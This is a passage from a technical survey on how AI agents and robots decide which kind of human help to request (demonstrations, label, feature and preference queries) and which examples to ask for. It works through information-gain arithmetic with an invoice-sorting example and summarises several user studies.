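Rules about colour and shape are unusually easy to put into words, and the learners in these games could not ask questions. Sumers and colleagues point out that people still teach music, dance and cooking by demonstration, although all three have plenty of specialised vocabulary. But language also taught harder tasks better in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), even though the simulated agents started without a shared language and had to devise their own ways of signalling. Here,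 though, demonstrations taught the easy tasks better.

### What a demonstration adds

A demonstration supplies the method when an agent doesn't know how to do something. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, gave an agent 85 tasks in Google Slides, with and without a record of the actions each task needed. The agent passed 76.7 per cent of the 43 vaguely described tasks without a demonstration, 86.0 per cent with the actions in a plain list and 90.7 per cent with the same actions grouped under named subgoals. Demonstrations made no real difference on the 42 precisely described tasks. One vague task was to add contact information to a slide that had no text box for it. Without the demonstration, the agent tried to write in a box that didn't exist. The demonstration included the keystrokes for inserting one.

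Nobody requested these demonstrations, and the gains come from only a few tasks. The grouped list turned six failures into passes, and the plain list's improvement could be chance. The agent also ran on an old model, Claude Sonnet 4, and current models probably know more of these procedures already. The vague tasks were marked generously, based on whether the changes were reasonable and not on whether a particular user would have liked them. So the demonstrations helped the agent carry out its tasks, but it is unclear whether they taught it any particular user's preferences.

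A recording can also include things that nobody thought to list. If the bookkeeper opens last month's invoice to compare bank details before she files the landlord's invoice, the recording captures a check that questions about currency, amount or supplier would not have uncovered. The agent still has to notice the check and work out its purpose. Other details are easy to show but hard to describe. In the 3D-design study by El Alaoui and colleagues, the gap was widest for a door that people had to copy from an animation. Three of twelve finished it with speech alone, and all twelve finished it when they could also point and gesture.

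In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), the agent did request its demonstrations. It wrote a program to control a two-armed robot, ran it, looked at what had gone wrong and rewrote it. It could ask a person for help as it worked. The researchers compared several kinds of help on one task, plugging a charger into a socket. A person could reset the scene up to ten times for the agent's own attempts. The researchers then froze the finished program and ran it 30 times.

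| Help | When the agent got it | Final success | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written advice | On request | 60% | 5.9 hours |
| Written advice and videos of human hands doing the task | On request | 73.3% | 3.8 hours |
| Written advice and robot demonstrations | On request | 86.7% | 3.7 hours |
| Written advice and robot demonstrations | All at the start | 53.3% | 7.2 hours |

For a robot demonstration, a person moved the robot's arms through the task while the system recorded video, the path of the arms and their joint positions at critical moments. A video of human hands gives the agent the order of the steps, but the agent still has to work out how to do them with a gripper. This may be why robot demonstrations did best. An agent that asks after a failed attempt can request an example of the step that gave it trouble, whereas help at the start arrives before the agent knows what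 it will need.

These explanations are plausible, but the results are weaker than they look, because each row of the table is a single development run. The 30 trials all repeat one finished program, so they measure how reliable that program is, not how reliably a given kind of help leads to a good program. The run with robot demonstrations on request also did best in both comparisons, so if it was lucky, the effects of form and timing both look too big.

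The agent that received advice and robot demonstrations at the start did worse than the agent that never had a demonstration, which suggests that luck could matter a good deal. Bad timing may cancel out the value of a demonstration, but two runs with identical help may also differ by just as much. The gap between robot demonstrations and human video is only four successes in 30, which could be chance even if one ignores the differences between runs.

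The researchers then let the agent request robot demonstrations for eight tasks and use a simulator when it chose. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the coding agent, the finished programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, including all 30 with the charger. The method works, but it is unclear how much of the success came from the requests, because seven of the eight tasks had no comparison run without them. The limit of ten resets also did not count the resets needed for demonstrations, and nobody measured the effort of the person who moved the arms.

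### What a demonstration costs

That effort varies greatly with the task. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) had 144 people give four kinds of help. Half worked on a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags, and half on captions for photographs. Each person gave demonstrations by flying the craft or typing a caption, gave examples a thumbs up or down, chose the better of two examples, and marked the best part of a flight or the part of a photograph that best justified its caption.

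Flying the craft took less time than choosing between two videos of flights, and people felt more confident about it. It was also their favourite kind of help to give in the game, although they reacted more slowly to a side task while flying than while giving a thumbs up or down. For captions, people liked giving a thumbs up or down best.

This seems to conflict with the 24 seconds that people needed to show Simon how to add salt, but the tasks were very different. Judging a flight means watching it, which probably takes about as long as flying one. Guiding a robot's arm takes much longer than saying yes or no to a pour one has just watched. If the invoice agent asks the bookkeeper to show it how to file one invoice, she only has to drag the mouse, which is hardly more work than answering a label query. Demonstrating how she reconciles the month's accounts might take her an afternoon.

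Marking the best part was the slowest kind of help in both halves of the study, and people rated it the most demanding and frustrating. Koppol and colleagues put corrections in the same category because both require the person to decide where to step in. But they did not test corrections, and an invoice in the wrong folder is surely easier to spot than the best three seconds of a flight. The agent may also learn from what the person leaves unchanged. If the bookkeeper moves one of five invoices, she has implicitly approved the other four, provided she looked at them.

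With robots, the time and effort a demonstration takes also depend on how the person controls the machine. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods across 168 demonstrations by eight people. The participants moved the arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching) or steered it with a joystick or with hand gestures that a sensor tracked. Wrapping a cable around a fixture took 24 seconds by hand, 65 with the joystick and 75 with gestures. All the participants found kinesthetic teaching easiest, and they rated its mental demand at 1.7 out of 7, against 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for gestures.

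The quickest method did not always give the best recording. When the robot replayed demonstrations of picking up a peg and dropping it in a bowl, it succeeded 99 per cent of the time with those made by joystick, 93 per cent with gestures and 88 per cent with kinesthetic teaching. Kinesthetic teaching did best on the other two tasks, which needed finer control, but only 58 per cent of its cable replays worked. The robot didn't have to generalise, because it was repeating a recorded movement in the same arrangement. Most failures came from slips such as a loose grip or a missing last step, so an agent that requests a demonstration can't assume it will get a good one.

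Eight people are too few to settle which interface is best. Kinesthetic teaching also requires someone who can stand next to the robot and move it, which can be tiring. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tried preference queries as a substitute for demonstrations, and people rated the physical demand of answering them at 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire. In the earlier study by Merker and colleagues, a separate group rated the physical demand of guiding a robot's arm by hand at 31.7.

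Preference queries take up a lot of a person's time when there are many of them. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how fast a kitchen robot should move around them, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it was doing. Participants watched videos of the robot and gave their views in three ways. A questionnaire about each setting took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and comments in their own words took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The third method was to compare 153 pairs of settings, and participants had finished about 41 when the researchers stopped them after half an hour. At that rate, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. An agent that chose its pairs carefully would need far fewer, so this is close to a worst case.

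The participants rated free comments as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, even though the comments took two minutes longer. The comments ranged from four words to more than 200, and a language model turned them into rules for the robot. Shankar and colleagues did not include demonstrations, which many people with paralysis could give only with great difficulty, if at all.

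## Choosing which kind of help to request

An agent that can ask for several kinds of help needs a way to compare them. Most methods start with expected information gain, which is how much a question would reduce the agent's uncertainty, averaged over the possible answers. The better methods also weigh that gain against the trouble the question causes.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose that after one recording the invoice agent gives a probability of 0.5 to the currency rule, 0.3 to the amount rule and 0.2 to the new-supplier rule. Its uncertainty, or entropy, is

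H = −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.49 bits

where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An answer that settled the matter completely would be worth 1.49 bits, and no question about these three rules can be worth more.

The agent could ask whether a 400-euro invoice from a known supplier belongs in Review. Only the currency rule would send it there, so the agent expects a "yes" half the time. A "yes" leaves no uncertainty. A "no" rules out currency and leaves amount at 0.6 and supplier at 0.4, which is 0.97 bits. The average of the two is 0.49 bits, so the question is worth 1.49 − 0.49 = 1 bit. In general, for a question q with possible answers a,

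gain(q) = H(before) − Σ P(a) × H(after a)

| Question | Chance of "Review" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Does this 2,200-dollar invoice from a new supplier go to Review? | 1.0 | 0 bits |
| Does this 300-pound invoice from a new supplier go to Review? | 0.2 | 0.72 bits |
| Does this 5,000-pound invoice from the landlord go to Review? | 0.3 | 0.88 bits |
| Does this 400-euro invoice from a known supplier go to Review? | 0.5 | 1 bit |
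| Which of these matters: currency, amount or supplier? | – | 1.49 bits |

The last figure depends on the bookkeeper answering reliably. If the agent asked her to file the 400-euro invoice instead of asking whether it belongs in Review, the agent would still gain 1 bit, because she has only two folders to choose from.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write information gain another way, as the agent's uncertainty about what the person will answer minus the person's own uncertainty about what to answer. A good question is therefore one whose answer the agent cannot predict but the person can give easily. An older method, volume removal, looks only for answers that the agent cannot predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it would rate a choice between two identical options as a perfect question, since nobody can predict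 the answer. In their studies, 15 people answered questions about simulated tasks and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Both groups found the questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal.

### Setting the gain against the cost

Bıyık and colleagues have the agent pick the question with the highest value of

gain(q) − cost(q)

and stop asking when even the best question scores below zero. To subtract one from the other, the developer has to express the cost in bits, which means deciding how many bits a second of the bookkeeper's time is worth. Dividing the gain by the cost avoids that decision, but the result gives no point at which to stop.

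The timings from the 2012 experiment with the robot Simon show how much depends on what one counts as cost.

| | Gain | Time to answer | Bits per second of answering | Time to ask and answer | Bits per second overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label query about the 400-euro invoice | 1 bit | 3.3 s | 0.30 | 17.4 s | 0.06 |
| Feature query: which of these matters? | 1.49 bits | 7.2 s | 0.21 | 16.7 s | 0.09 |

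The label query yields more bits per second if only the answering time counts, and the feature query yields more if the time the person waits while the robot asks also counts. An office agent doesn't have to act out a pour, so the answering time is the better guide for the bookkeeper. But these times come from questions about pouring cereal and soft drinks, and the label query's lead depends on a few people who misunderstood Simon's feature queries. Without them, the mean answer to a feature query took 4.1 seconds, which would give 0.36 bits per second. That would put the feature query ahead, since it matches the label query at just under five seconds.

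Half the time, one label query is enough, and half the time the agent needs a second query to decide between amount and supplier. That makes 1.5 label queries on average, or about 5 seconds of answering, against 7.2 for the feature query. An agent that subtracts a penalty for answering time and looks only one question ahead can miss this. If the penalty is 0.1 bits per second, the feature query scores 0.77 and the label query 0.67, so the agent picks the feature query even though label queries would resolve the same uncertainty in less time on average. Bıyık and colleagues look one question ahead because finding the best sequence is, in general, computationally intractable.

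Measuring information in bits also counts all uncertainty equally, whether or not it affects the agent's work. If none of the next forty invoices comes from a new supplier, learning whether new suppliers matter won't help the agent process them.

### A rule that is not on the list

Suppose the bookkeeper really sends invoices to Review when they have no purchase order number, like the one in the recording, and the agent has never considered this rule. It asks about the 400-euro invoice from a known supplier, then about a 300-pound invoice from a new supplier. Both have purchase order numbers, so she says no each time. By elimination, the agent wrongly concludes that the amount is what matters, even though it calculates that it has gained all 1.49 bits.

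The agent would discover its mistake if it asked a third question, about the landlord's 5,000-pound invoice, which has a purchase order number. She would say no, which would eliminate every rule still on the list. But the agent is already certain that she would say yes, so it calculates a gain of zero from asking and never asks.

The feature query may do no better, because she may pick whichever of currency, amount and supplier sounds closest. Reserving some probability for "something else" helps. Suppose the agent reserves 10 per cent and assumes that an unknown rule would send any given invoice to Review half the time. After the two "no" answers, it is 92 per cent sure of the amount rule, and the question about the landlord's invoice is worth 0.17 bits, which may be enough to justify asking. An open question such as "Why did this one go to Review?" could get her to name the purchase order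 number directly, but an agent cannot calculate the value of an answer it has not anticipated. The algorithms below all share this weakness because they start from a fixed list of features.

### Four kinds of help on one scale

With the invoices, it is easy to see what each answer rules out. With a robot's movements it is harder to compare a demonstration with a "yes". Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, in *INQUIRE* (2022), do this by treating every answer as a choice that accepts some paths and rejects others. A demonstration accepts the path the person shows and rejects every other path from the same starting point. A correction accepts the changed path and rejects the robot's. A preference accepts one of two. A "yes" to a label query accepts the robot's path over all the alternatives, and a "no" does the reverse. The probability of any answer, given reward weights w, is then

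P(answer | w) = Σ exp(β w·φ(τ)) over accepted paths ÷ Σ exp(β w·φ(τ)) over accepted and rejected paths

where φ(τ) is the list of feature totals for path τ and β is the rationality parameter. The robot samples possible paths and weights, works out the expected gain of the best question of each kind, and asks the question with the highest gain.

INQUIRE accounts for cost by dividing each gain by the logarithm of the cost. Fitzgerald and colleagues used example costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference query and 5 for a label query. Because of the logarithm, a demonstration needs only 1.86 times the gain of a label query to beat it, even though its cost is four times as high. The result also depends on the units. If all four costs were ten times higher, the demonstration would need only 1.35 times the gain, although the relative costs would be the same. Dividing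 by the cost itself would avoid this dependence on units.

In most of the simulated tasks, which included landing a spacecraft and arranging a pizza, INQUIRE asked for one demonstration and then switched to preference queries. In a task where demonstrations were unavailable, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections first. When it also accounted for the effort each kind of query required, it asked more label queries, at a point that varied by task. On average across the tasks, it learned more accurately than robots that used only one kind of help or always took three demonstrations before moving to preferences. It did especially well when every question had to start from the same situation, because a second demonstration would be almost identical to the first.

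The simulated teacher never made mistakes. INQUIRE also cannot choose the situation it asks about, so an invoice agent using it would choose the best kind of help for whichever invoice came next.

### Asking about features, or not asking

INQUIRE has no feature queries. *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries* (Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova, 2018) describes a system that has one, for a robot learning which objects count as a main dish, snack, fruit or drink. The robot could ask for an example of a category, ask what an object in view was, or make a single feature query, asking which features were useful for telling the categories apart. Many of its 90 features were irrelevant, such as the positions of its own joints. When the robot requested an example, the teacher chose which one to give, as the bookkeeper would if the agent asked for "an invoice that goes in Review".

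Some versions of the robot asked for help in a fixed order, starting with the feature query. Another version simulated the plausible answers to every possible question to estimate how much each question would improve its learning. It then asked the best question, or none if it expected no improvement. It measured learning by combining how sharply it could separate likely from unlikely members of a category with how evenly its examples covered the four categories.

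On a lunch-packing task, the performance of robots that started by asking about features levelled off after about 20 questions. Robots that only collected examples or only asked for labels took about 40 questions to level off and still did worse. A robot that chose questions at random improved sharply in the runs where it happened to ask about features, so most of the benefit probably came from that one question.

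Staying silent helped when the scene changed slowly. In a second task, food changed form as someone prepared lunch, for example from a whole banana to a sliced one. When the scene changed only every 20 steps, the robot that could stay silent spread its 60 questions over 374 steps and beat all the others, which had used up their questions on near-identical scenes by step 60. When the scene changed at every step, it did no better than the robots that followed the fixed orders. The invoice agent is in a similar position if the same three suppliers send invoices all week and a new one appears on Friday.

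The teacher in these experiments was one of the researchers, who presumably knew which features would be useful. The silent robot's measure can also make its categories look sharper when the robot becomes more confident, even if it is wrong. The measure leaves out the teacher's effort, so the robot asked for examples in 32 to 52 per cent of its questions, compared with 13 to 20 per cent for the fixed order that used all three kinds of question.

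### The chance that nobody answers

A busy person may ignore a request. If the bookkeeper replies to 95 per cent of yes/no questions but only 60 per cent of questions about her rules, the label query is worth 0.95 bits on average and the feature query 0.89. This reverses their order, even before the agent considers the effort each answer takes.

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, build this chance into the choice. Their robot has to learn which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. It first picks the situations to ask about, then picks the format f with the highest value of

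ψ(f) / [V(f) × C(f)] + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person replies in format f, C(f) is the cost, t is the current round number and n(f) is how many times the robot has received that format so far. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The second term makes the robot more likely to try formats it has seldom used.

Anand and Saisubramanian call V(f) the information gain and want the robot to maximise it, but it is in the denominator, so a higher V(f) lowers the score. V(f) measures the gap between the feedback the robot has received and what its model has learned from that feedback. Dividing by it favours formats whose feedback the model has learned well. That could be sensible, but V(f) is based on past answers, whereas expected information gain measures how much the robot can expect to learn from the next one. If someone never gives demonstrations,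 n(f) stays at zero for that format and the second term stays very large, so a robot that followed the formula literally would keep requesting demonstrations.

In four simulated tasks, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives, including a robot that always chose the format requiring the least effort from the person and one that always chose the format most likely to get a reply. The best order of formats varied by task. When the robot had to push a box, comparing its actions with demonstrated ones worked better before corrections, but in the vase task, corrections worked better first. The simulated people answered immediately and accurately, and the robot knew their reply rates in advance. Those rates never changed, whereas a bookkeeper is much less likely to reply at the end of the month.

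### Whether to start with demonstrations

INQUIRE usually began with a demonstration, and Bıyık and colleagues give a theoretical reason for doing so. A demonstration contains the same information whenever the person gives it, but an agent that has already seen it can ask more informative questions. They prove that using demonstrations before preference queries yields at least as much information as the reverse. The proof assumes that choosing questions one at a time produces the best series, which is not guaranteed. In simulation, starting with demonstrations was consistently better, though by a small margin.

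The theorem covers demonstrations that the person gives unprompted, like the bookkeeper's original recording, so it supports using that recording before asking anything. It does not show that the agent's first request should be for another demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that when an agent can request more than one kind of help, the best order may depend on how burdensome and informative each kind is.

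One demonstration can replace many preference queries, each of which gives at most one bit of information when there are two options. In a driving simulation, a robot learned as much from one demonstration and 10 preference queries as from 30 queries alone. Matching that combination took 35 queries alone for landing a spacecraft and 20 for a robot arm. Further demonstrations helped less. Three worked better than one for the spacecraft, but for driving they did so only in the early stages. For the arm, three worked worse than one, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations with it.

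Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 preference queries. They thought the mixed method trained the robot better, and they preferred to use it again. They did not find it significantly easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each query, or more than 11 minutes in total.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the best kind of feedback to request depends on how many requests the person will tolerate. With only five randomly chosen pieces of one kind of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most, because each one implies that the path shown is better than many others. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations.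 Comparisons can rank two bad options, while a perfect demonstration shows only the best one. For example, the bookkeeper could file a thousand invoices correctly without revealing whether she would rather have one suspicious invoice missed or ten routine ones sent to Review unnecessarily. The agent could find out by asking her to choose between those two outcomes.

Larian and colleagues count a demonstration as one query, however long it takes, and they assume in their analysis that the teacher makes no mistakes. The second assumption matters more, because a teacher's mistakes can change which kind of help is best.

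### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the bookkeeper always files invoices correctly but names the right feature only eight times in ten when asked about her own rule. If her errors are split evenly between the other two features, the feature query yields 0.61 bits instead of 1.49, and the label query is clearly better at 1 bit. If she also gets one in ten label queries wrong, the label query yields only 0.53 bits.

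Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied demonstrations and comparisons from simulated people moving around a grid. Demonstrations were more informative when the rationality parameter β was high, as one might expect, since each amounts to a choice among all possible paths. When β was low, comparisons were more informative, even though the person was equally reliable at both.

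The reason is that many possible paths reveal little about what the person wants, and an erratic demonstrator often produces one of them. For a comparison, the robot can choose two options that differ in a useful way, so even a noisy answer reveals something. The same could be true of a bookkeeper who has a headache. If the agent asks her to file an invoice, she may put it in any of twelve folders, but if it asks her to choose between the two folders it is unsure about, she can make only one kind of mistake.

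An agent that overestimates people's reliability will also misread their answers. Suppose the currency rule is correct, but the bookkeeper hurriedly says that the 400-euro invoice does not go to Review. If the agent assumes she never errs, it cuts the rule's probability from 0.5 to zero, and no later answer can restore it. If it allows for one error in ten, the probability falls to 0.1 and returns to 0.5 when she gives the right answer about a similar invoice. Ghosal and colleagues also found in their simulations that overestimating reliability does more harm than underestimating it, and they advise developers who are unsure about β to set it too low rather than too high. They prove that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person makes no mistakes, a low β still leaves the true reward among the best-fitting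 ones.

The researchers also tested seven people, using slippery controls to make demonstrations hard. Estimating β separately for demonstrations and comparisons improved learning, especially when the robot could choose between the two. To estimate β, the researchers told people what to aim for and measured how well they did. To do the same, an office agent would have to ask the bookkeeper to file practice invoices by a rule the agent already knew, which she would probably find absurd. The calculation also doesn't account for her time.

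Ghosal and colleagues conclude that robots should not routinely learn from demonstrations first and then refine the result with comparisons. They cite Bıyık and colleagues as an example of this practice. Their conclusion is consistent with the theorem, which concerns demonstrations the robot already has. But it is a reason against asking an unreliable demonstrator for more, and it may help explain why three demonstrations with the robot arm were worse than one.

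### Another demonstration or an easier question

When the robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* found an underspecified feature, it asked the person to demonstrate again with that feature in mind. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same three researchers argue that this puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to show that feature. They think the robot should instead produce two paths and let the person pick one.

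Their robot starts with a bell-shaped distribution over the reward weights, learned from the demonstrations, and edits it in three ways. It keeps its beliefs about features that the person taught well. It discards its beliefs about underspecified features, so that every weight starts out equally plausible. For features that a language model labels irrelevant, it sets the expected weight to zero, with more certainty the more often the model gives that label in ten attempts. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about the underspecified features, so when the robot looks for the pair of paths with the highest expected information gain, it tends to find paths that differ in those features. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

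In simulations of a robot carrying a coffee cup or a kitchen utensil, the robot's top-ranked paths were 13.0 per cent better after five questions and 11.3 per cent better after ten with the edited beliefs than with ordinary preference learning from the same demonstrations. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent after four questions, when the robot was unsure both how close it could come to a person and whether the utensil could point at them. If the robot wrongly flagged a feature that the person had taught well, it discarded good information and started from a worse position.

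Twelve people then answered ten questions about each of two tasks under four conditions: with the edited beliefs, with the explanation, with both and with neither. Each change helped the robot recover the right reward, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Measured in standard deviations of the improvement across participants, the improvement over a robot with neither change was 1.36 with the edited beliefs alone, 1.55 with the explanation alone and 5.84 with both.

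The study simplified the robot's task. The robot always knew which feature was underspecified, and a simulated person provided its starting demonstrations. Participants had a list of the four things that mattered and had watched three good examples, so their answers did not depend on their own preferences. The results show that targeted comparisons work well once the robot has correctly identified what it is missing.

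The case for comparisons over demonstrations is weaker, because the researchers compared the two only on workload, not on how much the robot learned. People rated the overall workload of explained comparisons at 17.4 out of 100, and a separate group in the earlier study rated demonstrations at 24.2. That difference could be chance (p = 0.205). Most of it came from the physical effort of moving the arm, and without that item the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Comparisons without an explanation scored about 25, no better than demonstrations. The explanation lowered the workload significantly, but the edited beliefs did not affect it.

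Physical effort hardly matters for the bookkeeper, and comparing two ways of sorting five invoices may well take her longer than filing one. Physical effort matters more with a robot that carries knives, and it also makes sense to show the robot's bad options in a simulation before anyone risks them in a kitchen.

Comparisons leave some things out, and explanations can make this worse. People who focus on the laptop show how they feel about it, but not how much it matters compared with a spilt cup. In the simulations with one underspecified feature, robots that gave explanations learned quickly, then got worse as the questions continued. The weights have a limited total size, so as the robot became more certain about the laptop, the weights on everything else shrank. One participant in the study was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. The researchers suggest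 widening the explanation as the robot learns, but they have not tested this.

A person can also choose only from the options offered. In a kitchen with a stove and a cat, few of the available paths stayed well clear of both, so the robot had few pairs of paths from which it could learn to balance the two. The bookkeeper may have the same difficulty. Suppose she would have sent the landlord's invoice back to him for a purchase order number, but the agent offers her only Review and the ordinary folder. She can pick the better of the two, and the agent may never learn that she would have sent the invoice back.

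## Choosing which example to request

After the invoice agent decides to ask for a demonstration or a judgement, it must choose which invoice to ask about. It can let the bookkeeper pick one, describe the kind of invoice it wants, or show her a particular one. Letting her pick is the least work for the agent, but people don't always choose the examples a learner needs.

### What people choose when left to themselves

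For some simple rules, theorists have worked out the shortest set of examples that leaves only one rule standing. Suppose the bookkeeper sends an invoice to Review only if it is both foreign and over 1,000, and the supplier doesn't matter. She has already filed the 1,400-euro invoice from a new supplier. Next she should change everything that doesn't matter, by sending a 1,400-euro invoice from a familiar supplier to Review. Then she should change the things that do matter, one at a time, by putting a 1,400-pound invoice and a 400-euro invoice from that supplier in the ordinary folder. For rules of this kind, where an invoice must have every one of the required features, the hardest case needs

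min(r + 2, n + 1)

examples, where n is the number of features and r is the number that matter. Here that is four. It is still four with 16 features of which two matter, because one example can change the other 14 all at once.

People seldom teach like this. *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010) describes an experiment in which 24 people used pairs of paper cutouts to teach the robot Simon what a "house" is. A house had a pink triangle on top and a square underneath, and three other features didn't matter. Five examples would have been enough. Fourteen people got Simon to classify every pair correctly, but only six ruled out every other definition, and those six took nearly eleven examples on average. All but two people sensibly started with a house. But only two ever showed a house that changed all three irrelevant features together, and only about a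 third of the non-houses were as informative as they could have been.

A larger online study gave similar results. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, asked 80 people to teach a simulated robot a category of cartoon faces, such as angry ones. The web page highlighted the features that mattered, and the best teacher would earn a bonus. Even so, only 17 people gave enough examples to rule out every other possible definition of the category, and one person found the optimal sequence.

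People may also give examples in an order that doesn't suit the learner. In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu had 31 people teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants arranged photographs along a ruler from least to most graspable, then showed some of them to the robot, which was not actually learning. A robot that knew the arrangement and needed only the cutoff could have learned it from the two photographs on either side, but nobody started there. Twenty people started with the most graspable object and six with the least, and most explained that they wanted to begin with clear examples.

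That may be reasonable if the learner doesn't know which feature to look at. Suppose the invoice agent knows there is a cutoff on something, but it could be the amount, the date or the number of lines. Put every measure on a scale from 0 to 1, with the true cutoff at ½ on the amount. The agent sees one Review invoice with amount a and one ordinary invoice with amount b, then picks at random among all the cutoffs that fit both. Khan and colleagues derive its expected error:

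[(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

Here c is the total difference between the two invoices on all the irrelevant measures. If the invoices differ on any of these measures and both amounts are right at the cutoff, the error is ½, no better than a coin toss, because the agent will attribute the difference to something irrelevant. With c at 1 and the most extreme amounts, the error is 0.375. If the two invoices are identical in every other way, c is zero, and the error approaches zero as the amounts approach the cutoff. Borderline examples are therefore excellent when everything else stays the same, but this is hard to arrange with photographs of food and furniture.

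### Telling people what to choose

An agent can try to improve the bookkeeper's choices with teaching guidance, or instructions about what kind of examples to give. In the second part of the 2010 study, 20 people taught a simulated Simon the house without instructions, then taught it an "ice cream". For the ice cream, half were told to "try to teach Simon with as few examples and questions as possible". The other half were given the optimal strategy in plain words: show an ice cream, change everything that doesn't matter and show another, then show things that differ from an ice cream in only one property.

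| | No instructions | "As few … as possible" | Strategy explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out every other definition | 8 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Simon classified everything correctly | 18 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Simon's mean score over the first five examples (optimal: 0.82) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Estimated time to perfect classification | 86 s | 80 s | 56 s |

Asking people to be efficient didn't give them a better strategy, and some of them stopped too early. Explaining the strategy made teaching significantly faster than asking for efficiency did, though the times cover only the people who got Simon to classify everything correctly. Both groups had also practised on the house, so comparing the two prompts is more reliable than comparing either with no instructions. Seven of the ten people given the strategy got the ice creams right. The group's mistakes were in the non-examples,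 where many people changed one property and then changed it again to another value, which gave Simon no new information.

In the 2014 study, a further 80 people taught the faces with this kind of step-by-step guidance. After as many examples as the optimal sequence needed, the robot could correctly classify 82 per cent of faces on average, against 39 per cent without guidance. The robot answered only when it was certain, so both figures are stricter than ordinary accuracy. By the end, 41 people had ruled out every rule but the correct one, compared with 17 without guidance. Only 17 of the guided teachers followed the guidance perfectly, although 57 reported no problems with it, so an agent can't rely on people to notice when they have strayed from its instructions.

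Few real tasks come with an optimal sequence to explain, so Cakmak and Thomaz also tried looser advice, telling people to choose examples of the category that are very different from each other and non-examples that almost belong to it. For the faces, the 40 people given this advice did better than people given no guidance but worse than people given the steps. Several didn't know how many examples to give or when to stop.

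They tested the same advice on two other tasks, with 20 people in each condition. In one, people picked photographs to teach a program to tell polar bears from other animals. After five photographs, the programs with guided teachers were significantly more accurate (p = 0.046), but both groups' programs finished close to perfect because there were only 50 photographs to learn. In the other, people drew with a mouse to teach a program to recognise the Greek letter alpha. The guided group's programs were still significantly more accurate at the end, and the teaching took less time on average.

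A description of the wanted example can also mislead the teacher, as it did with the polar bears. Guided teachers often chose a particular photograph of a panda, because pandas look like polar bears to people. But the program compared only colours, and by colour that panda was far from the borderline. The bookkeeper would likewise judge what is "nearly" a Review invoice by features the agent may not have.

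### Who should choose which part

Of the two kinds of example in the optimal sequence, one is better chosen by the bookkeeper and the other by the agent. The bookkeeper knows which features are irrelevant, so she can change them all at once. The agent doesn't know this, so if it changes two features and the invoice ends up in the ordinary folder, it can't tell which change was responsible. But it can easily change one feature at a time, since that takes only repetition and record-keeping, which a person would find tiresome.

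In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011), ten teachers each gave two varied examples of the category, then pressed a button that let the learner ask about cases of its own choosing. All ten ruled out every rule but the right one, with an optimal or nearly optimal number of examples. Teachers in another group, who could use the button as they liked and got no advice on the first two examples, did not find the optimal sequence.

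For the invoices, the agent could ask, "Could you show me another invoice that goes to Review but is as different as possible from this one?" If only the currency matters, the bookkeeper might pick an invoice for 400 euros from a familiar supplier, which eliminates both the amount rule and the new-supplier rule. The agent can then ask about single changes itself. The experiment was small and used a simple kind of rule. Its teachers were also given the rule in advance, whereas the bookkeeper may never have put hers into words.

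### Examples chosen to help

Other evidence suggests that people are better teachers than this. In Ouyang and Frank's *Pedagogical learning* (2017), 39 people wrote as many short strings of characters as they liked to teach a friend four rules, such as "exactly five digits". Without guidance, they tended to write a string that fitted the rule and then edit it slightly so that it didn't, such as 12345 followed by 1234A. When strings that differed by only a character or two were grouped together, each person's list had 3.3 groups on average, against about five expected by chance. Such groups usually started with a string that fitted the rule.

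These people had an easier job because they could change a character with one keystroke and were imagining a human learner. Ouyang and Frank also didn't measure whether the lists ruled out every other rule, and some people gave only one example. So the studies don't really conflict. People often know what a telling contrast looks like, but they don't reliably supply all the contrasts that a program needs.

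A learner can get more out of such examples by assuming that the teacher chose them to help. An ordinary learner considers only which rules fit. The learner that Ouyang and Frank propose also considers how likely a helpful teacher would be to choose these examples if a given rule were the right one:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(a helpful teacher gives these examples | rule)

With some settings, this raised the probability of the correct rule from 0.25 to 0.8, and it never did noticeably worse than the ordinary method. However, the learner chose among only three rules each time, and its model of a helpful teacher used examples that people had written for those rules.

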